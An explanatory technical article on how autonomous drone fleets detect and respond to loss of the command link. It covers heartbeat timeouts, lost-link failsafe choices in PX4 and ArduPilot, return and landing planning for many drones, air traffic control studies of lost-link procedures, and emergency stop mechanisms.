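# Human Override and Emergency Stop for Autonomous Drone Fleets During Communication Loss

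## What counts as losing contact, and how does a drone know?

A drone fleet is a group of uncrewed aircraft that people supervise through one control system. Fleets monitor building sites, inspect offshore wind farms and search for survivors after disasters, and armed forces also fly them. Software on each aircraft keeps it stable and follows a planned route, while a human operator watches the whole fleet and intervenes when something goes wrong. The operator needs a radio link to do both. When the operator can't reach a drone, any decision they would have made has to wait or come from rules loaded before takeoff. The problem of human override and emergency stop during communication loss is how to write those rules and how to return control to a person afterwards.

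Suppose one operator at a control station supervises twenty multicopters, drones with several upward-facing propellers, as they inspect the pylons of a long power line. Each cruises at 20 metres per second. The operator's screen connects over the internet to a fleet server, which stores the inspection tasks and sends commands to the drones through the mobile phone network. A separate short-range radio lets neighbouring drones exchange their positions. If they also used that radio to divide up the pylons among themselves, the fleet would be a swarm. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026) describes central control over a mobile network as the usual set-up for flying several drones at once. Engineers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, are working on a decentralised mesh network that should suffer less from interference.

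### Four connections that can fail

The command link is the two-way data connection between the control station and a drone. Aviation documents call it the C2 link, for command and control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets international standards for it. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021) treats the link as one "logical connection, however physically realized". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) describes a typical physical chain, which runs from a 4G or satellite radio link to a core network that manages the traffic, then over a dedicated line or the internet to the operator's control unit. If the chain breaks completely at any point, the operator can no longer command the drone or receive reports on its position, battery and health.

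The link between the operator's screen and the fleet server is part of the same chain. If it breaks in the power-line example, the operator sees a frozen map of all twenty drones, but the server still exchanges messages with every aircraft. The drones therefore detect no fault and keep inspecting pylons without human supervision. Only the server can detect this break, and only if its designers made it check that the screen is live and a person is in front of it.

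When the vehicle-to-vehicle link drops, the operator keeps full command of each drone, but the drones have less information about one another. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, point out that a drone needs its neighbours' positions to keep a safe distance, and that without this information drones may survey the same ground twice. Karakasis and Saad list mostly mundane causes of dropouts: distance, radio reflections at low altitude, antennas that swing out of line during a sharp manoeuvre, interference, weather and failed hardware. They also observe that a team searching efficiently spreads out, which weakens its links. They therefore treat dropouts as a normal condition of flight.

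A drone receives satellite navigation signals directly from satellites, not over the command link. If it loses them, the link may still work perfectly, but the drone cannot carry out many of the operator's commands, because "go to pylon 14" and "return to base" both require it to know its own position. In PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, the fallback depends on what position data remain. In autonomous flight, a return needs a valid global position and a landing needs at least a local estimate; a multicopter with neither can only descend. The UK regulator warns that a badly designed drone could interfere with its own positioning, because some command-link transmitters operate in bands next to the satellite navigation signals.

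### Override, emergency stop and re-tasking

An operator who has contact with a drone can override it, stop it or re-task it. An override is a human command that replaces what the automation is doing, as when the operator takes drone 7 out of its inspection pattern and steers it around a crane. An emergency stop ends a drone's task at once, either by making it hold its position in the air or, at the extreme, by flight termination, which means cutting the power or releasing a parachute and accepting the loss of the aircraft. Re-tasking gives a drone a different task, as when drone 8 takes over the pylons that drone 7 left. Unlike an override, re-tasking doesn't require a human, because software can do it. Delay matters more for a stop than for re-tasking, because a minute's delay could let the drone hit the crane rather than just postpone the inspection of some pylons.

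The term "emergency stop" comes from factories and is misleading for drones. The stop button on a factory press cuts the power and the machine comes to rest safely, so engineers can wire the button so that a broken cable also stops the machine. A multicopter, however, stays up only while its motors turn. PX4's kill switch stops all of them immediately, and the manual warns that a vehicle in flight "will start to fall!" The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds, but in that time a falling object drops about 120 metres, ignoring air resistance, which is roughly the maximum height the UK regulator gives for flying on a 4G link.

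The milder responses don't switch the drone off either. PX4 ranks its automatic actions by severity, from a warning through holding position, returning and landing up to stopping the motors and terminating the flight. Holding, returning and landing are all manoeuvres that need battery power and working controls. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it holds by circling. A designer therefore cannot have the drone simply switch off when it loses contact with the operator, and must choose a manoeuvre for it to perform instead. The best manoeuvre depends on where the drone is.

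### From a missed message to a declared loss

A drone can detect only that messages have stopped arriving, not that its operator has gone. For this to work, messages must be sent even when there is nothing to command, so systems use a heartbeat, a short message sent at a fixed rate. MAVLink is a messaging standard that many drones and ground stations share. Its *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* describes the common practice on radio links, where each component broadcasts one heartbeat a second and treats another component as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive. MAVLink doesn't fix either number because the right values depend on the channel.

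Software on the drone runs a timer that resets to zero whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a preset limit, called the timeout, the software declares the link lost and starts a failsafe, an automatic response to a detected fault. *GCS Failsafe*, the corresponding manual page for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, gives a default timeout of five seconds. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* gives a default of ten seconds for the company's drones, which users can change to anything from 5 to 300. ArduPilot's timer stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, so the failsafe will not trigger on a drone that takes off without ever having had a working link.

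A single drone usually runs several such timers. PX4 has one for the hand-held controller, one for the data link to the ground station and one for an external computer that steers the aircraft, in addition to its position checks. The controller's timer has to be short because the drone keeps following the last stick position it received until the timer expires. A drone on a planned route can wait longer because it still has a route to follow. For most failsafes, PX4 then makes the drone hold position for a set number of seconds before it does anything more drastic, which gives a person time to notice and intervene.

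A heartbeat can make a crashed system look healthy, and a late one can make a working link look lost. MAVLink tells developers not to send heartbeats from a separate software thread that has no information about the rest of the component, because that thread will keep reporting a healthy system after everything else has crashed. A heartbeat proves only that the code for sending heartbeats is running. In a PX4 user forum thread, *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a developer traced repeated disconnections to a heartbeat that arrived a fraction of a second late on a slow prototype. The ground station dropped the vehicle, then reconnected when the next heartbeat came, and the packets sent in between were lost.

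ICAO's standard, adopted in March 2021 and applicable from 26 November 2026, describes the same sequence more formally. The sequence starts in a nominal state, in which the link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight actively, safely and in time. When the link is no longer good enough, an interruption begins and the system enters the "lost C2 link decision state". It can stay there no longer than the lost link decision time, which is the maximum wait before either the aircraft system or the remote pilot must declare the link lost. The system returns to the nominal state if the link recovers before then, and otherwise enters the lost link state.

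Under ICAO's definition, a link counts as interrupted when data arrives too late or too corrupt to trust, as well as when it stops arriving. A drone could receive every heartbeat eight seconds late and have no usable link, but a timer that only counts arrivals would not detect a problem. The standard leaves the length of the decision time to the safety requirements of the airspace and does not specify a number of seconds.

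Usage also varies. In the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025), the US aviation regulator's dictionary for pilots and controllers, "an interruption or loss of the control link" counts as lost link, with no minimum duration. The FAA treats lost link as a condition that has been planned for, and says the aircraft will then perform a predictable or planned manoeuvre. If the pilot has no control and the aircraft is not behaving predictably, the FAA calls it a "flyaway". Below, "lost link" means the state declared after the timeout, as it does for ICAO.

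Actual numbers appear only in the guidance around the standard. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA simulation study of large cargo drones by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, cites a 2020 working paper for an ICAO panel that set default decision times of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. The study compares judging when a link is lost to judging when a phone call is lost on a train entering a tunnel. The sound breaks up, then conversation becomes impossible though fragments still get through, and the call drops only some time later. Any point in that stretch could count as the moment of loss, so the standards define one by rule.

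The NASA team also lays out the whole event on a timeline, which RTCA, a US standards body, uses in its 2023 guidance DO-400:

- The link degrades, and the decision time runs out. At this point, T0, the aircraft counts as lost-link and its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, switches to the code 7400.
- From T0 to T1 the aircraft generally continues on its current route, so that controllers and other traffic have time to react.
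- At T1 it begins whatever its lost-link procedure prescribes next, such as a hold or a diversion.
- At T2 the link comes back.
- At T3 the pilot and air traffic control have agreed on how the flight should proceed, and the event is over.

The gap between T2 and T3 is the part that small-drone software can most easily skip. Regaining radio contact does not immediately restore control, because the aircraft may be somewhere the operator does not expect, halfway through a manoeuvre that other people have already planned around. ICAO therefore requires the remote pilot to act before an aircraft can go from the lost link state back to nominal. No action is needed after a brief interruption that ends within the decision time. The rule also prevents a drone from switching back and forth between its task and its lost link behaviour when the link comes and goes every few seconds.

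Four minutes is much longer than a multicopter's five or ten seconds, but the difference is reasonable. Controllers expect a cargo aircraft to keep to its cleared route, and a hasty deviation could be worse than waiting. A multicopter ten metres from a live power line has less time to wait.

### When only one direction fails

The FAA defines the command link as an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that carries its status back. The two can fail separately because each depends on its own transmitter and on the noise around its own receiver. Karakasis and Saad make the same distinction in their model of drone-to-drone radio, where a working path from one drone to another doesn't show whether the path back works.

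If drone 12 in the example loses its uplink, the operator still sees its position and battery level updating and may not realise anything is wrong until a command has no effect. On board, heartbeats stop arriving, the timer expires and the drone starts its failsafe, which the operator can watch. Losing the downlink is worse. The drone still receives every heartbeat, so its timer never expires and it keeps working as though fully supervised, while the operator sees a frozen icon. A stop command would probably get through, but no acknowledgement can come back, so the operator cannot tell whether the drone has stopped.

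A drone cannot detect this second failure from a plain heartbeat sent by the ground, so the message needs to include information about the return path. NGCP, a student drone project, uses a status field in which the ground station reports whether it is receiving most of the vehicle's telemetry, about half of it, or too little to use. If the drone receives a clear message with the status "disconnected", it can then treat the link as broken. Under ICAO's approach, monitors in both the aircraft and the control station must alert the pilot if transmission has ceased or if reception has ceased, as separate conditions, and if the monitor itself fails.

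There is less test evidence on partial failures than the definitions suggest. Sakakeeny and colleagues acknowledge that an uplink or a downlink can fail alone, but they simulate only a total and permanent break, both for simplicity and to examine the worst case. That is a fair choice for a study of air traffic, but a total break is arguably not the worst case for supervision, because both ends can at least detect that something has happened.

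### How long to wait

A short timeout reacts quickly but mistakes ordinary radio noise for a loss. The trade-off can be put in numbers. Let the ground send one heartbeat a second, and let each have a 10% chance of going missing, independently of all the others. The link is in working order throughout, so every declared loss is a false alarm. With a rule of *n* misses in a row, a false alarm starts whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next *n* do not. For a loss probability *p* the number per hour is therefore

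3,600 × (1 − *p*) × *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, this comes to about 0.03 false alarms per drone-hour, or about one every 31 flight hours. A hobbyist can tolerate that rate, but a fleet of 100 drones would have about three false alarms an hour, each of which sends a healthy aircraft into its failsafe and takes up some of the operator's attention. The twenty drones on the power line would have about two every three hours.

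Waiting for ten misses instead of five divides the rate of false alarms by 100,000, which practically eliminates them, but the drone flies farther before it responds. At 20 metres per second, it covers 100 metres in five seconds and 200 metres in ten, on whatever course it held when contact ended. If the loss is real, the longer wait adds 100 metres of flight that the operator can't control.

Real losses cluster, but the calculation that makes ten misses look like an easy choice assumes that each heartbeat is lost independently. A drone that passes behind a hill 160 metres wide at 20 metres per second is in radio shadow for eight seconds, and it misses all eight heartbeats, not a random tenth of them. The ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio spectrum use, warns that changes in propagation, or interference, can interrupt the link for longer than it can tolerate, in which case ICAO's standards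 require the aircraft to enter the lost link state.

Suppose the average loss stays at 10%, so that 360 heartbeats still go missing every hour, but that they go missing in bursts with an average length of three seconds. Once a burst has begun, each further heartbeat has a two-in-three chance of being lost as well, where before it had one in ten. The results change out of recognition:

| Pattern of losses (10% on average) | Misses before declaring | Declared losses per drone-hour | Per hour across 100 drones | Distance flown first at 20 m/s |
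|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.03 | 3 | 100 m |
| Independent | 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 | 200 m |
| Bursts averaging 3 s | 5 | 24 | 2,400 | 100 m |
| Bursts averaging 3 s | 10 | 3 | 310 | 200 m |

On a bursty link, doubling the wait from five misses to ten cuts the alarms by a factor of about eight, compared with 100,000 when misses are independent. The ten-miss rule on a bursty link raises nearly a hundred times as many alarms as the five-miss rule on an independent one. These alarms are also not obviously false, because the operator really could not reach the drone for ten seconds. Whether that warrants a failsafe depends on what the drone was doing at the time. ICAO's decision time requires this judgement, which no formula can make.

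A designer therefore needs a record of how long the gaps last on the actual route, which an average loss rate does not show. The UK Civil Aviation Authority is considering a set of standard link-quality measures from JARUS, an international group of drone regulators. The set includes availability (the probability that an exchange can start when needed) and continuity (the probability that it then finishes in time). Both are useful for choosing a provider, but neither measures how long an outage lasts once it has begun.

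### When many drones fall silent together

The figure of three false alarms an hour across 100 drones also assumes that drones lose contact independently of one another. This is about right when hills block the signal, because each drone has different terrain around it. It is wrong when the fault is in something the drones share. In the power-line example, all twenty drones send their data through one gateway, the machine that connects the mobile network to the fleet server. If each drone were independently out of contact 1% of the time, the chance of finding all twenty silent at any given moment would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if the gateway is down just 0.1% of the time, all twenty are silent for one hour in every thousand.

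Backup radios help less when they share a point of failure. The UK regulator considers 4G with two SIM cards or two radios probably adequate for the second and third of its six risk levels. If two independent mobile connections each work 99% of the time, at least one will be working 99.99% of the time. If both go through a gateway that works 99.9% of the time, the total falls to 99.89%. The gateway then causes nearly all the remaining outage, and a third SIM card would barely change it. An outage of the Starlink satellite network has cut off a group of uncrewed boats in much the same way, and a jammer can do this deliberately by drowning out radio reception over an area.

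A shared failure is also harder for the operator to manage. Single losses are spread over a shift, so a person can deal with each in turn. When the gateway stops, twenty identical timers run out within about a second of each other, and all twenty drones begin their failsafes, perhaps heading for the same landing site.

The operator at the control station can easily see how many drones have lost contact. If twenty drop out at once, they probably share a cause, whereas a single loss probably comes from that drone or its surroundings. ICAO also requires the link provider to notify the operator of any unscheduled degradation and its likely duration. The drones receive none of this information. Drone 12 misses the same ten heartbeats whether the gateway has failed or its own antenna has broken. It can tell that the problem is shared only if the vehicle-to-vehicle link still works and neighbouring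 drones report that they have lost the operator too.

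## What should each drone do while it is out of contact?

Drone 12 cannot tell whether its own antenna has broken or the whole fleet has lost its gateway, so one stored rule has to serve in both cases. The rule usually begins with a standby mode, a behaviour such as hovering or circling that keeps the drone safe while it waits for contact. Waiting drains the battery, though, so the rule also needs a next step. Designers have six responses to choose from:

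| Response | What it protects | What must still work | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The task, and other people's ability to predict the flight | Navigation, and a route that stays safe without supervision | The next stretch needs a human decision |
| Hold | People and aircraft nearby, and the chance to resume the task | A position estimate and spare battery | The drone is waiting in a radio shadow, or needs the battery to get home |
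| Return | The drone, and the chance to regain a direct radio link | Global position, a valid home point, battery for the whole trip | Home has moved, or other drones are using the same path |
| Divert | The drone, when home is too far away | As for return, plus a stored list of other sites | Nobody has checked that the site is free |
| Land | Other air traffic | A local position estimate and clear ground below | The drone is over water, a road or a crowd |
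| Terminate | People whom a runaway drone could reach | A parachute, or empty ground below | A milder response would still work |

Holding position can prolong the loss of contact, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The hill in the earlier example puts a drone in radio shadow for 160 metres. At 20 metres per second and with a five-second timeout, the drone declares the loss after 100 metres and stops, three seconds before it would have regained contact. It then hovers in the shadow until something else forces it to leave, probably a low battery. Continuing is the better rule on that stretch, unless the route beyond the hill crosses a road that the operator has to check first.

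Large drones traditionally return to base when they lose contact. *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA study by Fern, Rorie and Shively, explains that they typically do this because a direct radio at the base can pick them up again. That reason does not apply to the power-line fleet when the gateway fails, because the gateway cannot reach a drone at base any better than one over pylon 14. Returning still brings the drone to people who can see it and change its battery. Skydio drones return by default when the data link drops, and Skydio's parameter list marks the setting as read-only.

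In the two open-source autopilots, diversion is a kind of return. The user stores alternative landing sites, called rally points, and a multicopter running PX4 flies to home or a rally point, whichever is closest. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* also describes a version that excludes home and sends the aircraft to the closest rally point or the start of a planned landing, which suits a fixed-wing drone that needs a clear approach. However, the closest site may be occupied, and a drone without a link may be unable to tell.

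### The settings in one autopilot

A "lost link rule" involves several decisions. According to the current PX4 manual, the user sets a timeout for the data link and then an action, which can be disabled, hold, return, land, disarm or terminate. Disarming stops the motors. Termination turns off the controllers and moves every output to a preset value, which can release a parachute.

The drone holds briefly between the timeout and the action, as mentioned earlier, and the user sets the length of this hold as a "reaction delay". If the delay is zero, the drone acts as soon as the timeout ends. Suppose the power-line operator chooses a timeout of 10 seconds, a delay of 25 seconds and return as the action. A drone flying at 20 metres per second when it loses contact continues for 200 metres, hovers for 25 seconds and turns for home 35 seconds after the last heartbeat. The PX4 documentation suggests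 a longer delay for long-range flights, so that a patchy connection doesn't repeatedly trigger a return.

During the delay, a person can override the failsafe, usually by switching flight mode from the hand-held controller or the ground station. Moving the controller's sticks does not override it. An override needs a working link, but drone 12 is kilometres from anyone with a hand-held controller and has lost contact with the ground station. For drone 12, the delay only gives the link more time to recover.

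PX4 offers two ways to continue a mission after losing the link. Operators can disable the link-loss action, so that the drone always ignores the loss, or they can list the flight modes in which it does so. With the list, a drone on a planned route can fly on while one in another mode starts its failsafe. The hand-held controller has a similar list, for which an older copy of the PX4 manual names mission, hold and "offboard", the mode in which an external computer steers. However, a drone that ignores the loss in both mission and hold can finish its route and then hover at the last pylon until its battery failsafe acts.

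One setting makes a drone under manual control switch to hold when it loses contact with the hand-held controller, as though the user had ordered it. It is meant partly for people who fly several drones from one ground station, and it raises no alarm, so they don't get alerts about a loss they expected. If the drone can't hold, for instance because it has no valid position, the normal failsafe takes over. Loss of the data link is still treated as a failure and has its own action.

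When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action. Landing ranks above returning, so a drone set to return when it loses the controller and land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both. This rule selects one definite action for any combination of failsafes, which is useful when nobody can choose, but that action may not be the best one. A drone with those settings that loses both links over a reservoir will land in the water, even if it could have flown home. This happens because PX4 ranks actions by how abruptly they end the flight, while the damage depends on what is below the drone. PX4 publishes a simulation in which users can try combinations before they fly.

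### When position fails as well

A drone that loses both the link and its position has far fewer options, because it can neither ask for help nor navigate. As described earlier, PX4 falls back to a landing or a plain descent when the position data are too poor for a return. Losing the satellites doesn't necessarily invalidate the position at once. A camera that tracks the ground can keep an estimate going, and so can an airspeed sensor. The autopilot gives up on the estimate after a set time without any such measurement or, on a hovering aircraft, when the likely error grows too large. (A false satellite signal is more dangerous, because the drone then has a wrong position that looks valid.)

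Fixed-wing drones that lose their position estimate wait a little longer before descending. They circle at a constant bank angle for a set period in case the estimate comes back. The development version of PX4 adds an option to terminate the flight instead of descending, for drones that carry a parachute.

*Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link*, Lamprecht's draft emergency procedure for delivery drones, describes what the drone and its crew do when both systems fail. Possible causes include interference and a failed cell tower. The drone lands immediately, drifting with the wind as it descends. If it hits an obstacle and tumbles beyond set limits, its parachute opens. The pilot announces the double loss over the voice channel. If the link is still down after 15 seconds, the pilot notes the last known battery level, altitude, time, heading and speed, and the crew goes out to search for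 the drone.

A drone descending from 60 metres at one metre per second takes a minute to land. A wind of 5 metres per second can carry it up to 300 metres in that time, so the search area can be large. Beside a power line, that drift could easily take the drone into the wires. If the link comes back before the drone lands, Lamprecht has the pilot check for a full satellite lock, meaning at least 20 satellites, before ordering a return. The drone needs to know its position to fly home, even with the link restored.

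### How long can a drone afford to hold?

The latest safe moment to leave depends on the trip home. The available holding time is

battery time − (1 + margin) × (distance ÷ ground speed + time for climb and landing)

Suppose a drone has 18 minutes of flight left and is 6 kilometres from home. It flies at 12 metres per second, needs 2 minutes to climb and land, and keeps a 20% margin. The flight home takes 500 seconds, or 8.3 minutes. Adding the climb and landing gives 10.3 minutes, and the margin raises that to 12.4. The drone can therefore hold for about 5.6 minutes before it must head home.

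A headwind of 4 metres per second cuts the ground speed to 8 metres per second, and the distance then takes 12.5 minutes. With climb, landing and margin, the trip needs 17.4 minutes, so the drone can hold for only 36 seconds. At a headwind of about 4.3 metres per second, it cannot hold at all.

A fixed holding time is therefore dangerous. Five minutes would be fine in still air, but in the headwind it would leave 13 minutes of battery for a trip that takes 14.5 even without a margin. A fixed battery percentage has the same weakness because it ignores distance. PX4's "distance-aware return" uses a calculation much like the one above. It estimates the time needed to fly the return path, including climb, descent and landing, then adds a margin. When the remaining flight time falls to that total, the drone heads home, and it keeps going even if the estimate later improves.

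This protection has two gaps, which matter most when a drone is out of contact. First, it works with only two of the battery settings. With the others, PX4 only issues the warning "Low remaining flight time, return advised", which nobody receives if the link is down. Second, it needs an estimate of remaining flight time. If the autopilot measures the battery itself, the user has to enter the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without an estimate, PX4 neither triggers the return nor issues the warning, so only the failsafe based on battery percentage remains.

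### Twenty drones flying home

All of this assumes a single drone. When the gateway fails, twenty drones with identical settings start for home at nearly the same time. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, each returns at one preset height, though it may fly lower close to the destination, and lands on arrival unless the user has set a delay. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* gives a default return height of 15 metres, or higher if the drone is already near that height and has a minimum climb to make. These defaults do not keep the drones apart. PX4 can react to position reports from nearby traffic, but its possible reactions are again to warn, hold, return, land or terminate, so a command to return helps little when two drones are already returning.

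The obvious remedy is to give each drone its own height, but there isn't much room. With layers 5 metres apart, starting at 30 metres, the twentieth drone would fly at 125 metres, above the UK regulator's rough limit of 120 metres for 4G flights. The layers are also imprecise. ArduPilot's *QRTL Mode*, which covers fixed-wing drones with added lifting rotors, warns that the autopilot judges height mainly by air pressure, so the drone's actual height shifts when the pressure changes. Near sea level, a change of one hectopascal shifts the reading by about 8 metres. Drones that set their zero height at the same time will shift together, but one that took off an hour later will not and could end up in its neighbour's layer.

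Landing takes even more planning. Suppose all twenty drones are 6 kilometres out with 18 minutes left, as in the battery example, and each pad can accept one landing every minute. The first drone at each pad lands on arrival. In still air, each of the others can wait 5.6 minutes without using its margin, so a pad can serve six drones and the fleet needs four pads. In the headwind, no drone can wait even one minute, so the fleet needs twenty pads.

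With four pads, the operator could assign five drones to each and stack them at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 metres. If they land in order from the lowest up, none has to descend through another's layer. Drones bound for different pads would share heights, so the routes to the pads must not cross. Giving the drones different delays before they react to the lost link would also spread out their departures, although each drone uses battery while it waits. The operator has to plan all of this before the link fails, because no one can direct the drones afterwards.

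### Return plans that go out of date

A stored plan can be correct at takeoff and wrong an hour later. For example, ArduPilot keeps updating the home point while the aircraft is disarmed, then fixes it when the user arms the motors. A drone launched from a van will therefore return to where the van was at that moment, even if it has since moved. Assigned pads and heights can also become wrong if the drones swap tasks during the flight, as can a holding time calculated for the morning's wind if the wind changes. If the user changes the geofence settings during a mission, PX4 doesn't recheck the uploaded route against them while the drone is flying it.

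Nobody can correct a drone's plan once the link is down, but a fleet server can resend landing sites, heights and wind data at regular intervals while the link works. If it does so every five minutes, the plan is at most five minutes old when contact ends. The plan gets older during the outage, so a drone that also stores the time of the last update can switch to a more cautious response when the plan is too old.

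The FAA has measured the harm an outdated plan can do at a busy airport. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Terminal), Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) tested ten working air traffic controllers in a simplified version of the airspace around Oakland, California. The controllers worked in pairs, one handling arrivals and the other departures, on twelve scenarios with a lost link and three without. The simulated aircraft were a small jet and a propeller aircraft, both much larger than inspection drones.

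In two of the scenarios, the drone planned to land from the direction that suited the forecast wind. It lost its link, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its traffic, but the drone kept to its plan and landed against the flow of traffic. The controllers apparently held back departures to make room. About 20 aircraft took off per run, compared with 26 or 27 in the other arrival scenarios. The controllers ranked this the most difficult of seven situations, above two drones losing their links at once.

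### What air traffic controllers need

An up-to-date plan caused far less trouble. In the same study, a drone that lost its link on arrival and continued to the correct runway ranked as the easiest of the lost-link cases. It was less clear whether a drone that lost its link after takeoff should return at once or hold first. Runs in which the drone came straight back produced eight losses of separation, meaning that two aircraft came closer than the rules allow, while runs in which it made one holding turn first produced five. But the controllers ranked the version with the hold as slightly harder, and the counts are too small to show which is safer.

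The study by Thompson and colleagues came closest to a fleet failure when it tested two simultaneous lost links. Controllers rated the workload from these at 6.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 when a single arriving drone lost its link and continued to the runway. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the single-drone average includes departure controllers, who had almost nothing to do with the drone and gave an average rating of 1.7. Arrival controllers gave 6.2. All ten controllers agreed that published arrival and departure procedures were a workable way to tell them what a lost-link drone would do. Thompson and colleagues recommend letting each airport choose its own procedure, as long as every operator there follows the same one.

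The NASA study by Fern and colleagues compared sudden manoeuvres with delayed ones. Twelve retired controllers handled simulated traffic in busy Southern California airspace, where they all had experience. The traffic included one drone modelled on the Predator, a military surveillance aircraft. Each controller completed ten 17-minute runs, two for each version of the drone's behaviour. The drone flew normally, turned back one minute after losing its link, turned back after eight minutes, kept to its planned route with a small change of height, or made an emergency landing because of falling oil pressure.

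The safety and efficiency measures and the workload ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Losses of separation averaged 0.60 per run, ranging from 0.46 with the emergency landing to 0.83 when the drone turned back after one minute. The controllers nevertheless had a clear order of preference: the planned route, the turn after eight minutes, the turn after one minute, and the emergency landing. Fern and colleagues caution against taking the lack of significant differences as proof that the procedure doesn't matter. The controllers were unusually experienced, there was no run without a drone for comparison, and none of the procedures was designed to be disruptive. The controllers' preference for fewer and later turns is probably the more useful result.

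A second FAA simulation examined how long a drone should wait to turn after losing contact. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (En Route), asked ten active controllers to manage high-altitude traffic in 14 scenarios. After the drone began transmitting the lost-link code 7400, the controller waited one or four minutes to learn its new route. The drone then flew straight for two or four minutes before its first turn. The controller received the route automatically on screen, on paper from a supervisor, or by voice from the drone's pilot.

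How the new route was delivered made the greatest difference. Controllers have to enter the route into their system so that neighbouring sectors can see it. On average, they made the final entry 63 seconds after receiving the route automatically, 110 seconds after receiving it on paper and 228 seconds after hearing it by voice. With only two minutes before the turn, many were still entering the route when the aircraft turned. Nearly all had finished within seven minutes.

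Thompson and colleagues advise giving controllers the lost-link information within 2 minutes and avoiding any turn for at least 4 minutes after delivering the route, particularly without automation. These intervals can add up to six minutes of predictable flight, in which the slower of the two simulated aircraft, cruising at 214 knots, covers about 21 nautical miles. A multicopter with 5.6 minutes of holding time would run out of it before the six minutes ended.

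The support for the two numbers is uneven. The study tested delays of one and four minutes before delivery, but not two. Controllers preferred one minute and could accept four, but a quick message by voice left them too little time to prepare. The four-minute gap before the turn is supported mainly by the entry times and by comments afterwards, because the ratings were mixed. With the longer gap, controllers felt they had resolved the lost link slightly more safely but rated overall safety slightly lower. The study also never included more than one lost-link drone at a time, and Thompson and colleagues call for tests with several whose procedures conflict.

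RTCA's DO-400 guidance aims to give controllers the predictability they ask for. For each of eight phases (preflight, taxi, takeoff, departure, cruise, arrival, landing and post-flight), it lists what the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controller should do. According to Sakakeeny and colleagues' summary of the arrival rules, the aircraft first flies to the limit of its last clearance. If it is already on a published arrival route, it completes that route. It then flies to the starting point of the published approach in its flight plan, follows the approach and lands.

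In Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, Martin Koschel, a Reliable Robotics engineer who helped write DO-400, says the group started from the principle that predictability is critical to safe aviation. Before DO-400, the FAA had written separate procedures into lengthy waivers for individual aircraft. With a common standard, other pilots and controllers could predict a drone's behaviour without knowing its type or operator. When RTCA published DO-400, the FAA still had to consider it formally before it could become official regulatory guidance. The standard is also built around clearances and published approaches, which a multicopter inspecting pylons doesn't have.

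A drone that follows a predictable route while out of contact can still come too close to other aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 cargo flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 recorded flights from one day in January 2022. They counted a loss of separation when a drone came within 3 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The simulation had no controllers and the recorded aircraft couldn't react, so each loss of separation represents an aircraft that someone would have had to move. For drones arriving from Shreveport, Louisiana, the standard procedure led over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The median flight lost separation with six other aircraft, compared with five on the normal route. A detour around the busy area cut the median to three. This result supports letting each airport adapt the standard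 procedure, provided that controllers and pilots know the local version in advance.

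## How can an emergency stop work when no command gets through?

A stop command travels over the same link as other commands, so the outage that makes it necessary can also block it. Suppose the power-line operator has set the drones to continue their mission after losing the link, and the gateway fails. A site camera then shows a crane swinging across the route, 800 metres ahead of drone 12. The operator presses stop, but the command can't get past the gateway, so only equipment or rules already on board can stop drone 12 before it reaches the crane 40 seconds later.

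A stop can start in four ways:

| Trigger | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A command over the normal link | The path from operator to drone | The outage blocks it |
| A command over a separate termination radio | A second transmitter and receiver, within range | One more channel to maintain and protect |
| Silence | A clock on the drone | Harmless outages trigger it too |
| Crossing a boundary | A position estimate | It ignores hazards inside the boundary |

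Only a radio command lets a person choose when to stop a drone. A timer or a boundary can't respond to a crane that only the operator has seen, but it does limit how long or how far the drone can fly without supervision.

### A second radio

NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms, defines a flight termination system as "a system to immediately terminate flight". It separately defines an emergency recovery capability as a procedure that limits the risk to other people after a critical failure. The crew can command this procedure or the drone can start it automatically, and it may include flying a stored course to an unpopulated landing area. A large aircraft that can still steer should usually fly away from people before it comes down.

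A termination radio carries only one short message, so it can use a slow, long-range channel. The UK Civil Aviation Authority rates LoRaWAN, a low-power network designed for small sensors, as possibly adequate for an emergency connection at the second and third of its six risk levels. Satellite services for similar sensors may be viable in very remote areas and offshore. These ratings are for emergency command links in general. A radio that can cut the motors probably needs stronger evidence behind it, if only because an attacker could forge the message.

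The second radio also has to be independent of whatever has failed. If both radios feed one flight computer and that computer crashes, neither can stop the drone. PX4 accepts a termination signal from an external device wired to the autopilot, but the autopilot still has to act on it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a design for mixed swarms of aircraft and ground vehicles that puts the last guard at the actuators, outside the digital system. The guard can reject an unsafe command there even if the coordination software can't be trusted.

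### Stopping on silence

A lost-link failsafe that makes a drone hold or land is already an emergency stop triggered by loss of signal. Spot, a four-legged ground robot from Boston Dynamics, has a stricter version. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, every device or program registered as a stop endpoint must check in periodically. If one misses its deadline, or checks in but denies permission to operate, the robot turns off its motor power.

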